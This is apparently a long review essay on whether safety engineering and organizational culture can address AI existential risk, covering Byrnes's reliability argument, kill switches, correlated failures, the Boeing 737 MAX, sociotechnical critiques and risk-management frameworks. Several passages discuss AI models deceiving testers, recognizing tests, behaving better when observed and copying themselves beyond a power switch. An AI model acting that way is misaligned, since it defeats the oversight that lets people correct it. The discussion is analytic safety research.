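Achiam's confidence depended partly on his view of the risk. He thought a sudden jump to superintelligence extremely unlikely and put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at one in a million. Over a hundred years, he would say only that the chance was much less than 100 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz collects these remarks in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024) and disagrees with most of them. He accepts that ordinary safety practice is necessary and that some major laboratories fall well short of it, but he doubts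 that it is sufficient, except perhaps by making a company realize that it has to stop.

### Byrnes's reply

The fullest answer to the original charge is Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, published almost five years later, in February 2026. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. He worked on early designs and does not claim to be an expert in reliability.

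He says his colleagues needed to know what a device was supposed to do in every situation they cared about, and what temperatures, vibrations, loads or attackers it would face. They also needed a model that predicted the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its parts. They tested the device mainly to check that model. They shook, heated and irradiated it and compared the measurements with the predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something they had not thought of. A test that only yields a "pass" gives much less information. Even after these tests, they preferred not to trust a device until it had gone through a realistic full-scale trial.

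Byrnes then argues that nobody can write this kind of specification for a general AI. An engineer can specify that a sensor must report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with no more than a certain amount of noise. But someone might want an AGI to build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented the idea. An AGI would be valuable because it could do work that its owners cannot describe in advance. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check each one.

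Byrnes's last premise is that the first real use of such a system will differ from every safe test. Engineers could test the solar sensor for heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it entered the solar corona. Developers can run safe tests on an AGI, but those tests can't reproduce a world where many AGIs invent technologies and have a real opportunity to make their power permanent. He does not think gradual progress removes the difficulty. If you fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, it does not help to test one with a tenth of the yield and then one with two tenths.

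In the bomb example, a small test could be quite informative if physicists had a good theory of the reaction, since they could compare the test's temperature with their prediction and recalculate the danger at full yield. Without such a theory, they would learn only that the atmosphere did not ignite this time. AI developers are closer to this second case, because they have plenty of test results but no theory for predicting how far those results extend.

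Byrnes still thinks AI developers need engineering rigor. He calls the practices he has described "the bare minimum", without which the task would be hopeless rather than very difficult, and he hopes somebody will find a version that works for AGI. That version would probably specify the system's motives or disposition rather than its actions, but he admits he does not know how to do this. He adds that even if somebody worked it out, existing AI companies seem to lack the ability, the culture, the time and, in general, the desire to apply it, and he cites Yudkowsky's "Six Dimensions" in support.

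Achiam and Byrnes disagree less than Achiam's wording suggests. Both want far more rigor than AI companies have, but Achiam thinks established methods can supply much of it, while Byrnes thinks the necessary methods do not exist yet. Byrnes also says that whatever is right in Achiam's criticism applies to OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI put Achiam in charge of a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left the company by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The team had at most seven other employees and existed to promote the company's mission, so its end is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had followed his advice on specifications.

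### Specifying only what must not happen

Several engineers who commented on Byrnes's post thought he had set the requirement too high. One recommended Leveson's methods of hazard analysis, in which engineers list the outcomes they cannot accept and then the states in which outside events could produce them, without having to describe everything the system should do. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, the design has to prevent it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm, whatever the device is for. Another commenter pointed out that the law is already a long list of things Jeff Bezos may not do.

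Byrnes had anticipated the appeal to law. He argues that a clever AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would serve as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI will follow either. This somewhat understates the value of a long list, which can clarify the spirit where reasonable people would guess differently and gives testers something definite to check. According to another commenter, writing a huge specification is already a large part of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT, and it covers requests about bioweapons, medical advice and whether the model is conscious. But Byrnes's objection about guarantees still applies. A bridge designer uses a specification to verify the bridge, but an AI company cannot verify that a model trained on such a document will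 follow it in situations nobody has tried.

Anton Troynikov proposed working with what engineers understand. An AGI will need computing power and electricity, which people can measure and limit even though nobody can predict its business plan. For example, engineers could build a switch, isolated from every network, that cuts the power to a data center. Such a switch is far simpler than an AGI, and ordinary reliability methods apply to it.

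This seems the best of the proposals, because it asks engineers to specify only the control and its physical limits. It does not help if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or behaves so well that nobody wants to use the switch. The switch can also fail unnoticed. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer explains this problem in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). A driver notices a flat tire at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Emergency equipment tends to fail like the spare because people rarely use it, so refineries inspect it. A data center's power switch would also need regular tests, but each test would interrupt the company's business, so the switch's reliability would soon depend on whether managers allowed the tests.

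### Reliable parts and many copies

Another commenter thought Byrnes was asking safety engineering to solve too much at once. Vehicle engineers do not solve every problem that cars cause, the commenter argued, and AI developers could similarly aim for a 99.99 percent success rate against certain attacks on a single model. Byrnes replied that this was like engineering a car for a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometers an hour. He distinguished reliability (doing a certain thing in a certain situation) from robustness (continuing to do it when the situation changes). A car that is 99.99 percent reliable on the track may fail in cold rain. Similarly, he wrote, nobody had yet made a language model that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

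The commenter's proposal would be enough if people used AI only in isolated, controlled settings. Someone else in the discussion suggested roughly this, saying that systems that prove theorems or write software in isolation would be very useful, and that a few people could run the most powerful ones under strict controls. Byrnes answers that there is too much money in systems that can run whole companies unaided. If he is right, the engineering may be feasible, but somebody would have to stop companies from building the more profitable systems, which is a problem of incentives and governance.

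A commenter who engineers large distributed computer systems was more hopeful about redundancy, arguing that people will be aligning a data center full of artificial chief executives rather than just one. If 99.9 percent are aligned, "or all are aligned 99.9% of the time", the commenter said, the task resembles building a reliable institution from unreliable people, which humanity knows something about. The commenter had raised reliability from 99 percent to 99.99 or 99.999 percent in earlier work, but had never worked at 99.9999 percent or above.

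Having several AIs check a decision gives much less protection if they fail together than if they fail independently. Suppose one AI in a thousand is misaligned, independently of the rest, and three others check each important decision. The chance that all three checkers are misaligned is one in a billion. Now suppose instead that every AI is aligned except in the same one situation in a thousand. All three checkers fail in that situation, so the chance that they all fail is one in a thousand. Copies of one model have the same training, so the second case is a serious possibility. Using models from different developers would help, provided the developers had not all made the same mistake.

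Cost is another obstacle. A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems reported that each improvement beyond about three nines (99.9% reliability) becomes far more expensive, because engineers have to give up features and make changes more slowly. The commenter expected competition to eliminate any company that did this, which is the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

Adopting practices that do not fit can also do harm. A commenter on *High reliability orgs and AI companies*, an earlier post by the LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold, expected most lessons from aviation and medicine not to transfer, because checklists work best where people already understand the task. If a company adopts burdensome rules of little use, its staff may get used to breaking them because nothing bad happens when they do, a pattern called normalization of deviance. The commenter made an exception for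 a culture in which people report errors and managers treat them fairly. Such a culture is the organizational part of Achiam's advice, and Byrnes's arguments about specifications do not count against it.

### What a refinery would do

The ExxonMobil engineer gives another reason to take industrial practice seriously, which is that it includes rules for when not to proceed. In a well-run American refinery, the largest single risk that managers routinely accept is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. NASA's limit for one crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. For accidents that could kill thousands, mature industries require several layers of protection and do not begin an operation if they cannot establish that it is safe.

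For AI, the engineer takes the median estimate from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction. That is about four orders of magnitude above the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5 percent, both measures together would leave a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, at least about 17 times Compton's limit.

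These are rough guesses, as the engineer says, and the survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year. An assessor at a refinery would have decades of failure records, while an AI company has benchmarks, so safety engineers cannot yet estimate the risk from superintelligence. But the comparison shows that whether industrial practice allows a company to continue depends on the risk estimate. Achiam's estimate of one in a million, at least for the next ten years, is within Compton's limit, so a careful company may continue. The survey's figures are above the limit, so the same practice would require the company to stop.

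Safety engineering can also help companies see how their own training methods might mislead them. Developers sometimes place a model in a staged situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If it does deceive them, the failure is evident and they can investigate it. If they then train the model to pass such tests, they may be teaching it to recognize tests and deceive more skillfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. A company with a good safety culture would preserve the failed test as information, even when a launch date gave it a reason to train until the model passed.

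Some engineers who certify dangerous equipment are open to applying their methods to AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) drew on the engineering of systems such as aircraft flight control to analyze how AI companies might develop their safety frameworks.

### Whether the social problem can wait

Yudkowsky ranked the technical difficulty above the social one because he thought a few careful projects could not stop everyone else. In a September 2021 conversation published by MIRI, a participant objected that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he was not considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind", and that relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination, "we have a technical problem". A leading project might in principle use an aligned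 AGI to stop the next group, but he thought the leader would have two years or less, which was not enough time to align one that powerful.

His ranking therefore depends on what he expects people to do as well as on how difficult alignment is. Someone who thought a worldwide halt was as likely as a technical breakthrough could accept all his technical claims and still rank the problems the other way.

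In the same conversation he gave organizations a larger role than the ranking suggests. He wanted to run sizable machine-learning projects whose staff were trustworthy and did not publish, but said that nobody seemed able to do this. He thought any future that benefited from an unexpected technical success would probably need such projects, so he wanted to build them immediately. He also criticized what laboratories reward. He complained that researchers earned status and pay by publishing, which shortened the time left before AGI, and wished that DeepMind would let them keep results private without losing promotions.

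Arnold's *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) argues that the social problem cannot wait, because some technical plans already depend on solving it. These plans use weak AI to find ways of aligning somewhat stronger AI, keep the stronger system under control, and repeat. OpenAI's alignment plan was roughly like this. People mostly debated whether the techniques would work. Arnold assumes they do and looks at a step the plans usually leave unstated, in which the company examines the next system, finds it too dangerous, and pauses for as long as necessary.

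Arnold gives several reasons to expect that this step will fail. Signs of danger are subtle, and they are harder to notice when noticing them means abandoning a major plan. Employees who do not believe in the risk will work around precautions. Even a manager who wants to pause has to find other work for the capabilities researchers, and may keep postponing an awkward conversation with people who fear for their jobs. Some of them may quit and take what they know to a less careful company. Arnold concludes that everyone with influence, including senior engineers, has to treat being ready to stop as one of their main duties. It seemed to him that managers and researchers at AI companies ranked organizational quality among their top seven priorities, but he thought it had to be in the top three.

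Arnold acknowledges that his evidence is thin. Genesis, an Iowa hospital group, reported a large fall in its rate of serious safety events after about eight years of effort, but he could not find out what the measure meant. Because some people expected AGI in less than eight years, he infers that AI companies should start at once. He also relies on a former worker at a biological laboratory, who told him that staff put as little effort into safety as they could get away with and that managers argued for the lowest safety category available. His only evidence for the difference between seven priorities and three is his own decade of experience trying to change cultures.

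But his main point does not need this evidence. A plan that requires stopping when the next system is too dangerous fails in a company that cannot stop, however good its techniques are. The dispute over such plans has continued, mostly on technical grounds. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* builds on his earlier argument for trying extremely hard to use AI labor on the alignment problem. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), Michael Dickens objects that companies are counting on an untried method to solve a problem they do not expect to solve themselves.

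### A toy model of the disagreement

Hendrycks and Woodside's argument that the factors behind safety multiply also makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. In a toy model with invented numbers, let t be the chance that a technical solution to alignment exists when somebody needs it, and o the chance that the organization building the system then applies it. The chance of success is

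success = t × o.

Which factor is better to improve depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Success at the start | Gain from adding 0.1 to t | Gain from adding 0.1 to o |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1, o = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| t = 0.6, o = 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Someone as pessimistic about alignment as Yudkowsky is in the first row or worse, and should work on the technical problem unless improving organizations is more than five times as easy. Achiam's optimism about established methods puts him nearer the second row, where improving the organization is worth twice as much. Both could accept the model's priorities and still disagree about what to do, because they start from different values of t.

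The model is wrong if culture also affects t. A laboratory whose staff report odd results freely will probably learn more about its systems, and some of that knowledge may be part of the solution. If whatever adds 0.1 to o in the first row also adds 0.067 to t, success rises to about 0.10, the same as from adding 0.1 to t directly. The pessimist would then lose the reason for ignoring culture. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

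The choice of technical solution can also change o. If researchers raise t from 0.1 to 0.2 with a method so expensive that a company would use it only one time in ten, the gain is 0.01 instead of 0.05. A cheap method that managers can understand might be worth more than a better one they would refuse to pay for.

Several companies may also build dangerous systems. Suppose three do, each independently applies the solution with probability o = 0.3, and one failure is enough for disaster. With t = 0.6, the probability of success falls from 0.18 to about 0.016. Adding 0.1 to o at one company raises it by only 0.005, but adding 0.1 at all three raises it by 0.022, about eight times as much as adding 0.1 to t. This favors rules that bind every company over reforms at a single one.

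The most serious omission is the possibility of stopping. In the model, a company without a solution always fails, but it could also recognize that it has none and decide not to build. If r is the chance that it does so, then

success = t × o + (1 − t) × r.

With t = 0.1, o = 0.5 and r = 0, adding 0.1 to r raises the probability of success by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for t and 0.01 for o. The less likely a technical solution is, the more it matters whether the organization can stop, so pessimism about alignment is a poor reason for neglecting organizations. Yudkowsky would reply that if one company holds back, another will build superintelligence instead. In that case, r has to describe every possible builder, and a pause counts as success only while it lasts. MIRI later moved in this direction, and by 2024 its strategy was to try to stop AGI research entirely, although it expected that this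 probably would not work, according to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's commentary.

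## Sociotechnical approaches to existential risk

A study of an organization looks at how its members behave and what its managers reward. A sociotechnical study also includes users, regulators, and people affected by a system they did not choose. It considers who has the power to decide what counts as safe. A company might have an excellent safety culture by its own standards and still define accidents in a way that excludes some harm to outsiders.

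*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. One example is software that predicts crime. Developers may remove bias from its output, but if the police already patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests will become data for the next version. Testing the software alone would not reveal this feedback loop.

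Dobbe also adopts Leveson's account of what it takes to control a process. The controller, which may be a person or a machine, needs four things:

- a goal, including the limits it must enforce
- the ability to change the state of the process
- the ability to observe that state
- a model of how the process works

Dobbe applies these conditions to a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. He thinks the system had no adequate model of what its errors would do to people. But the most basic fault seems to lie in the goal, because nobody had firmly required the system not to condemn innocent families. Better engineering would not have supplied that requirement, which depended on someone with the power to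 set the goal caring about those families, or on the families having some power themselves.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new Airbus model. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes. In both cases MCAS had acted on false readings. The crashes killed all 346 people on the two planes.

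Dobbe's chapter covers the case in only a paragraph, but readers can trace the failures from the regulator down to the cockpit in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarizes the report's findings about the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which let Boeing employees carry out certification tasks on its behalf.

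| Controller | What it should have controlled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Boeing's design and certification work | It relied on Boeing employees, and Boeing had too much influence over its decisions |
| Boeing's managers | The design process, and information for pilots and the FAA | They gave in to pressure to compete with Airbus and withheld information about MCAS |
| Boeing's engineers | MCAS | They let it depend on one sensor and assumed pilots would correct a fault |
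| MCAS | The angle of the nose | It obeyed a false reading |
| Pilots | The aircraft | The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed |

The Lion Air pilots had the right goal and some ability to act, though MCAS could activate again after they corrected it. They were much worse off on the other two conditions. The warning meant to alert them when the plane's sensors disagreed did not work, and their manuals no longer mentioned MCAS. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the new system inconspicuous, because it was selling the plane as one that existing 737 pilots could learn to fly without simulator training.

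Representative Sam Graves nevertheless said that pilots trained in the United States could have handled both emergencies, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). Even if he was right, a plane that needs exceptional pilots to survive one faulty sensor is poorly designed. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and had judged the result catastrophic. Such evidence makes a diagnosis of bad safety culture convincing because the warning came before the accidents.

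Individual components may have worked as specified. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* reports that the MCAS software correctly implemented its requirements, which called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, however, found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. Both can be true if the programmers followed detailed instructions that conflicted with the broader aims of the design. Either way, Leveson's point that accidents can happen without broken components applies, because checking the code against the instructions could not have revealed the problem.

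The first crash should have alerted every level of the structure that a limit was missing. The FAA issued an emergency directive and analyzed the risk of further crashes, but let the planes keep flying until after the second crash. Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault.

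WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* notes that Democratic staff wrote the report and that the committee's Republicans did not endorse it. But the Transportation Department's inspector general also found that the FAA's structure did not make its staff independent enough. Dobbe's summary of the investigation lists five management and oversight failures, and only one, a "culture of concealment", is clearly about culture. The others are competition with Airbus, bad assumptions about technology and pilots, conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Reforming Boeing's culture might have produced more honest reports, but they would still have gone to a regulator that depended on Boeing.

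### A system that nobody understands

Following Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's arguments, alignment researchers can grant that Boeing was badly run and reply that a well-governed organization can still build a system it does not understand. The 737 MAX is a poor test of this reply because some people understood MCAS, whereas there may be nobody who understands a large AI model. According to the House staff, the plane's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, but other people could have explained it to him, and Boeing was able to redesign it.

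In terms of the four conditions, the developer of such a model might have a good goal and the power to switch the model off, but still be unable to tell what state it is in or predict what it will do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) offers some evidence of this difficulty. It reports that the testing organization Apollo Research could not treat its results for a Claude model as reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Much of alignment research tries to make this observation and prediction possible. A system safety engineer therefore has good reason to want that research, even if the people doing it do not know Leveson's work.

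In his 2025 response to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts, Dobbe describes what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what engineers can build with it, but nothing similar limits software, so developers keep adding to it until nobody can follow what it does. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. He concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that people should often use simpler systems where safety is critical.

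This answers the reply by advising against using the system. That is sound advice for a hospital or power company that can choose what to buy. It is less helpful for an AI company whose business is building general systems, or for a regulator dealing with such a company, unless somebody can make the company stop. If the danger begins during development, a customer's refusal to use the finished product also comes too late.

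Dobbe's other answer is that reliability is not the same as safety, so a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Aviation uses weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but pilots can compare them with current measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Conversely, a highly reliable face recognition system can help somebody persecute a minority. Unlike a forecast, however, an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being observed, and the people around it may then not get the measurements they need to compensate for its faults.

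Dobbe's work mostly does not address existential risk. The 2022 chapter does not discuss it. The 2025 response mentions loss of control as one of the risks in the international report, but it emphasizes climate damage, growing inequality and the weakening of democracy as global dangers. It also questions how the risks in the international report were chosen and which others might be missing.

### Who chooses the risks

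In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, argue that the technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate even for the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values an AI system should follow. They object to letting the people who worry most about catastrophic risks set the priorities for everyone else, though they do not rule out such risks.

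Participation does not help anyone understand a model, so the alignment researchers' reply is correct on that point. But the reply also strengthens Lazar and Nelson's case. If nobody understands a system, somebody still has to decide whether to run it, and technical knowledge cannot settle how much risk one group may impose on another. The ExxonMobil engineer's comparison with refineries raised the same problem, since a company that accepts a 5 percent chance of extinction also accepts it for people who have no part in the decision.

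The short editorial does not say how a wider public would make such decisions. A vote could approve a reckless project, and consultation can be a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the American AI industry which found that companies consulted outsiders mostly to learn what was commercially useful, usually began late in development, and rarely included affected people who were not users. Dobbe warns that system safety methods can also entrench existing power, because whoever draws the boundary of the system decides whose losses count.

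### Slow collapse and slow adoption

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh accepts existential risk from AI but reinterprets how it might arise. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), she contrasts a decisive risk, in which an advanced system causes a sudden catastrophe, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms together weaken a society. For instance, manipulation erodes trust, automated attacks make infrastructure less secure, and economic disruption weakens governments. Eventually, a shock that the society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

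The reply about poorly understood systems is weakest here, because each system on the accumulative path could be well understood and do exactly what its developer intended. Good internal governance would not be enough either, since a company that examined its products one at a time would find nothing wrong. Somebody would have to monitor how the harms from many companies combine.

The hypothesis is hard to test. Societies often recover from overlapping crises, and nobody knows where the threshold for permanent collapse lies. Almost any harm from AI could count as a contribution to existential risk, much as authors could credit almost any paper with improving safety culture on Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire. Kasirzadeh's distinction is most useful as a reminder that a problem that is already happening may still be related to existential risk. Casper and Mindermann similarly include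 a form of loss of control in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, alongside the more familiar case of a system that evades its controls.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from product development and from adoption by organizations, and argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept and treat catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. They recommend resilience, meaning policies that limit damage whichever forecast is right, and warn that concentrating AI in a few hands for safety's sake could make society more fragile.

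Narayanan and Kapoor answer the reply more directly than Lazar and Nelson do. They argue that auditing, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cutoffs let people control a system they don't fully understand. This is plausible for a system with narrow permissions and observable effects. But it still depends on observation, which a model can undermine if it recognizes tests, and on managers keeping permissions narrow when wider ones would earn more.

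Their argument about slow adoption also fits AI companies badly. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, but a developer can use a new model internally before anyone else has heard of it. Casper and Mindermann write that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and this use does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. They also report that revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400 percent in a year, though this does not refute the claim that deep adoption is slow, since a customer can buy a tool without reorganizing around it.

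### Culture is not an operating system

Kroll and colleagues go furthest in dismissing existential risk. They "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself", along with risks from hypothetical inventions, especially when these draw attention away from existing systems. In their view, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hendrycks are examples of writers who wrongly assume that AI is too novel for traditional ideas about safety. This is unfair to Hendrycks, who drew extensively on Perrow and Leveson in his later work.

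Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters: organizations misjudge risks, reward the wrong behavior, work in a constant rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators or users. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the suppression of bad news. A test by its risk staff showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, it collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. The account of Chernobyl is less reliable. Kroll and colleagues write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators, but the IAEA panel still faulted the staff for changing the test on the spot.

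The sociologist Susan Silbey criticizes engineers who treat safety culture like an operating system that a company can install. Culture gives people permission to act, for example by allowing a junior pilot to override a senior one. Whether the override works depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Appointing an official critic may therefore accomplish little. Experiments with teams have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when the others know the dissent is only a role.

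This warning applies to much of the advice that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave AI companies, since a company can appoint a risk officer and ignore her. Managers can still act deliberately on culture, and Dobbe recommends the "just culture" approach of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot. An organization decides in advance how it will judge risky acts, keeping those judgments separate from performance reviews and open to appeal. It then decides who will judge and who will choose the judges. These are procedures, but they affect whether employees believe that reporting a mistake is safe.

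Kroll and colleagues' best example comes from software companies. Engineers who keep large internet services running use an "error budget", an agreed amount of downtime. If a service exceeds it, the team can delay new features without having to argue for the delay again. Leaders can override the delay, but the company's norms discourage this. Kroll and colleagues attribute the error budget's success mainly to a political effort inside companies, which got leaders to commit in advance to protecting a long-term reputation for reliability despite short-term pressure to release products. They think a company can bind itself this way when it has a long-term interest in doing so, such as avoiding downtime. Where safety conflicts with both its short-term and long-term interests, they think pressure for safety has to come from outside the company, for instance through regulation.

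Kroll and colleagues use the same example to argue that AI is not exceptional, but it supports that claim less well. Like Hendrycks and Mazeika's nines of reliability, an error budget depends on counting failures, so it offers little guidance on a failure that nobody survives. Web servers also don't tend to hide their faults from the people who monitor them. Much later in the paper, Kroll and colleagues ask whether Leveson's methods need to change for AI, because developers often specify its behavior through data instead of step-by-step rules. This question is close to the alignment researchers' objection. The paper therefore treats that objection as an open research problem, although it earlier dismissed much of the concern behind it.

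### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, contributed to the July 2026 Singapore Consensus. It treats loss of control as a serious risk and defines it as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It concludes that current systems are not capable enough to cause this. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense.

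The Consensus also adopts part of the sociotechnical argument. Casper and Mindermann write that most safety failures stem partly from problems with how organizations identify and address risks. For example, a company that notices worrying behavior might quickly report it to senior staff and work on a remedy, or might play it down because of other priorities. They add that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier risk thresholds, and that audits of organizational safety are uncommon. They cite no count for the claim about most failures, so it rests on expert opinion.

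The main report gives system safety assessment one of its 13 numbered sections and about half a page, compared with nearly three pages for the evaluation of AI systems just before it. Half a page is still more than MIRI's agenda or *Concrete Problems* gave the topic. The organizers excluded policy research from the start, which explains some of the imbalance but also separates questions about companies' incentives from the technical work those incentives shape.

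The Consensus's definitions are narrower than its discussion. It repeats almost word for word the international report's definition of a system as models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. Dobbe had complained in 2025 that the report's definition left out the people who use the system. The Consensus also says that system safety assessments check whether a critical system keeps functioning as intended despite human error, insider threats or broken components. Leveson would call much of that reliability rather than safety. MCAS, for example, was unsafe because it kept functioning as its requirements specified after the sensor failed.

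The Consensus supports both sides of the dispute between alignment researchers and their critics. It reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Better-managed companies could have prevented those incidents by applying what they already knew. But the Consensus also finds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behavior, so even the best-managed company would have to decide whether to release a model without knowing all that it can do.

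## Risk management inside AI companies, from 2023

Nuclear operators, airlines and banks follow a routine called risk management to make decisions with incomplete knowledge, which AI companies also have to do. Since late 2022, several researchers have proposed ways for AI companies to adopt it. Over the same period, the companies wrote their own safety rules, mostly without using the older literature on risk management.

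*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk management as a cycle whose main steps are shared by most industries. An organization first decides who is responsible for what and sets a tolerance, which is a level of risk it will not exceed. In American aviation, for example, the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. The organization then identifies what could go wrong and analyzes how likely and how harmful each possibility is. It compares the results with the tolerance, treats any risk that is too high, and keeps monitoring, because both the risks and the safeguards change. The tolerance has to be set first because a company that has already seen its test results can choose a tolerance that its product meets.

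In risk management, "treating" a risk can mean transferring it to someone else or simply accepting it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) therefore uses "mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. The distinction matters because an AI company could formally treat a risk without making anyone safer.

### From a tolerance to thresholds

Campos and most of his coauthors worked at SaferAI, an organization that had analyzed AI companies' safety policies. They report that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind. They warn that without one, risk can rise with each new model while safeguards become less adequate.

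The framework translates risk tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often users get past the model's filters, is a proxy for the quality of the safeguards. The company sets thresholds for the two in pairs, so that a model with a certain score requires safeguards of a certain standard. The risk tolerance and the danger threshold together determine the safeguard threshold.

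A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how. Let T be the tolerated chance of some disaster in a year, and h the chance of that disaster if there were no safeguards. The safeguards must then prevent it with a probability of at least

1 − T/h.

With a tolerance of 1 percent a year, three increasingly capable models would need the following:

| Chance of disaster without safeguards | How reliable the safeguards must be | Risk if they are 95% reliable |
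|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 98% | 2.5% |

A company whose safeguards are 95 percent reliable may release the second model but not the third. Campos and colleagues say development must stop until the safeguards meet the required standard. They add that few safeguards exist for the worst risks, so in practice a company would mostly have to limit what its models can do.

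They acknowledge that nobody can yet link test scores to real-world risk with much confidence. The numbers also depend on the people who produce them. If staff report that the safeguards on the third model are 98 percent reliable when the true figure is 90 percent, the risk is 5 percent a year, which is five times the tolerance. The company's records would still list every threshold as met.

Campos and colleagues recognize this problem in a passage on risk culture. People several levels below senior management create and observe most risks, and each level has a reason to pass on good news. If each of four levels passes on 70 percent of the bad news it receives, only about 24 percent reaches the top. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend anonymous reporting, leaders who talk about safety convincingly, and a "speak-up culture" in which employees can raise concerns without fear. They also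 recommend doing most of the risk management work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

But the framework sets no threshold for safety culture. Its control indicators cover containing the model, deploying it, and showing that a dangerous model will not cause harm. A company could meet all of them without anyone examining its culture.

### Three lines of defense

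Who should do this work? Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts an answer that is common in finance, and assigns the work to three groups:

- The first line builds the product and is responsible for its risks. At an AI company, it runs from the leaders of individual research projects up to the chief technology or scientific officer.
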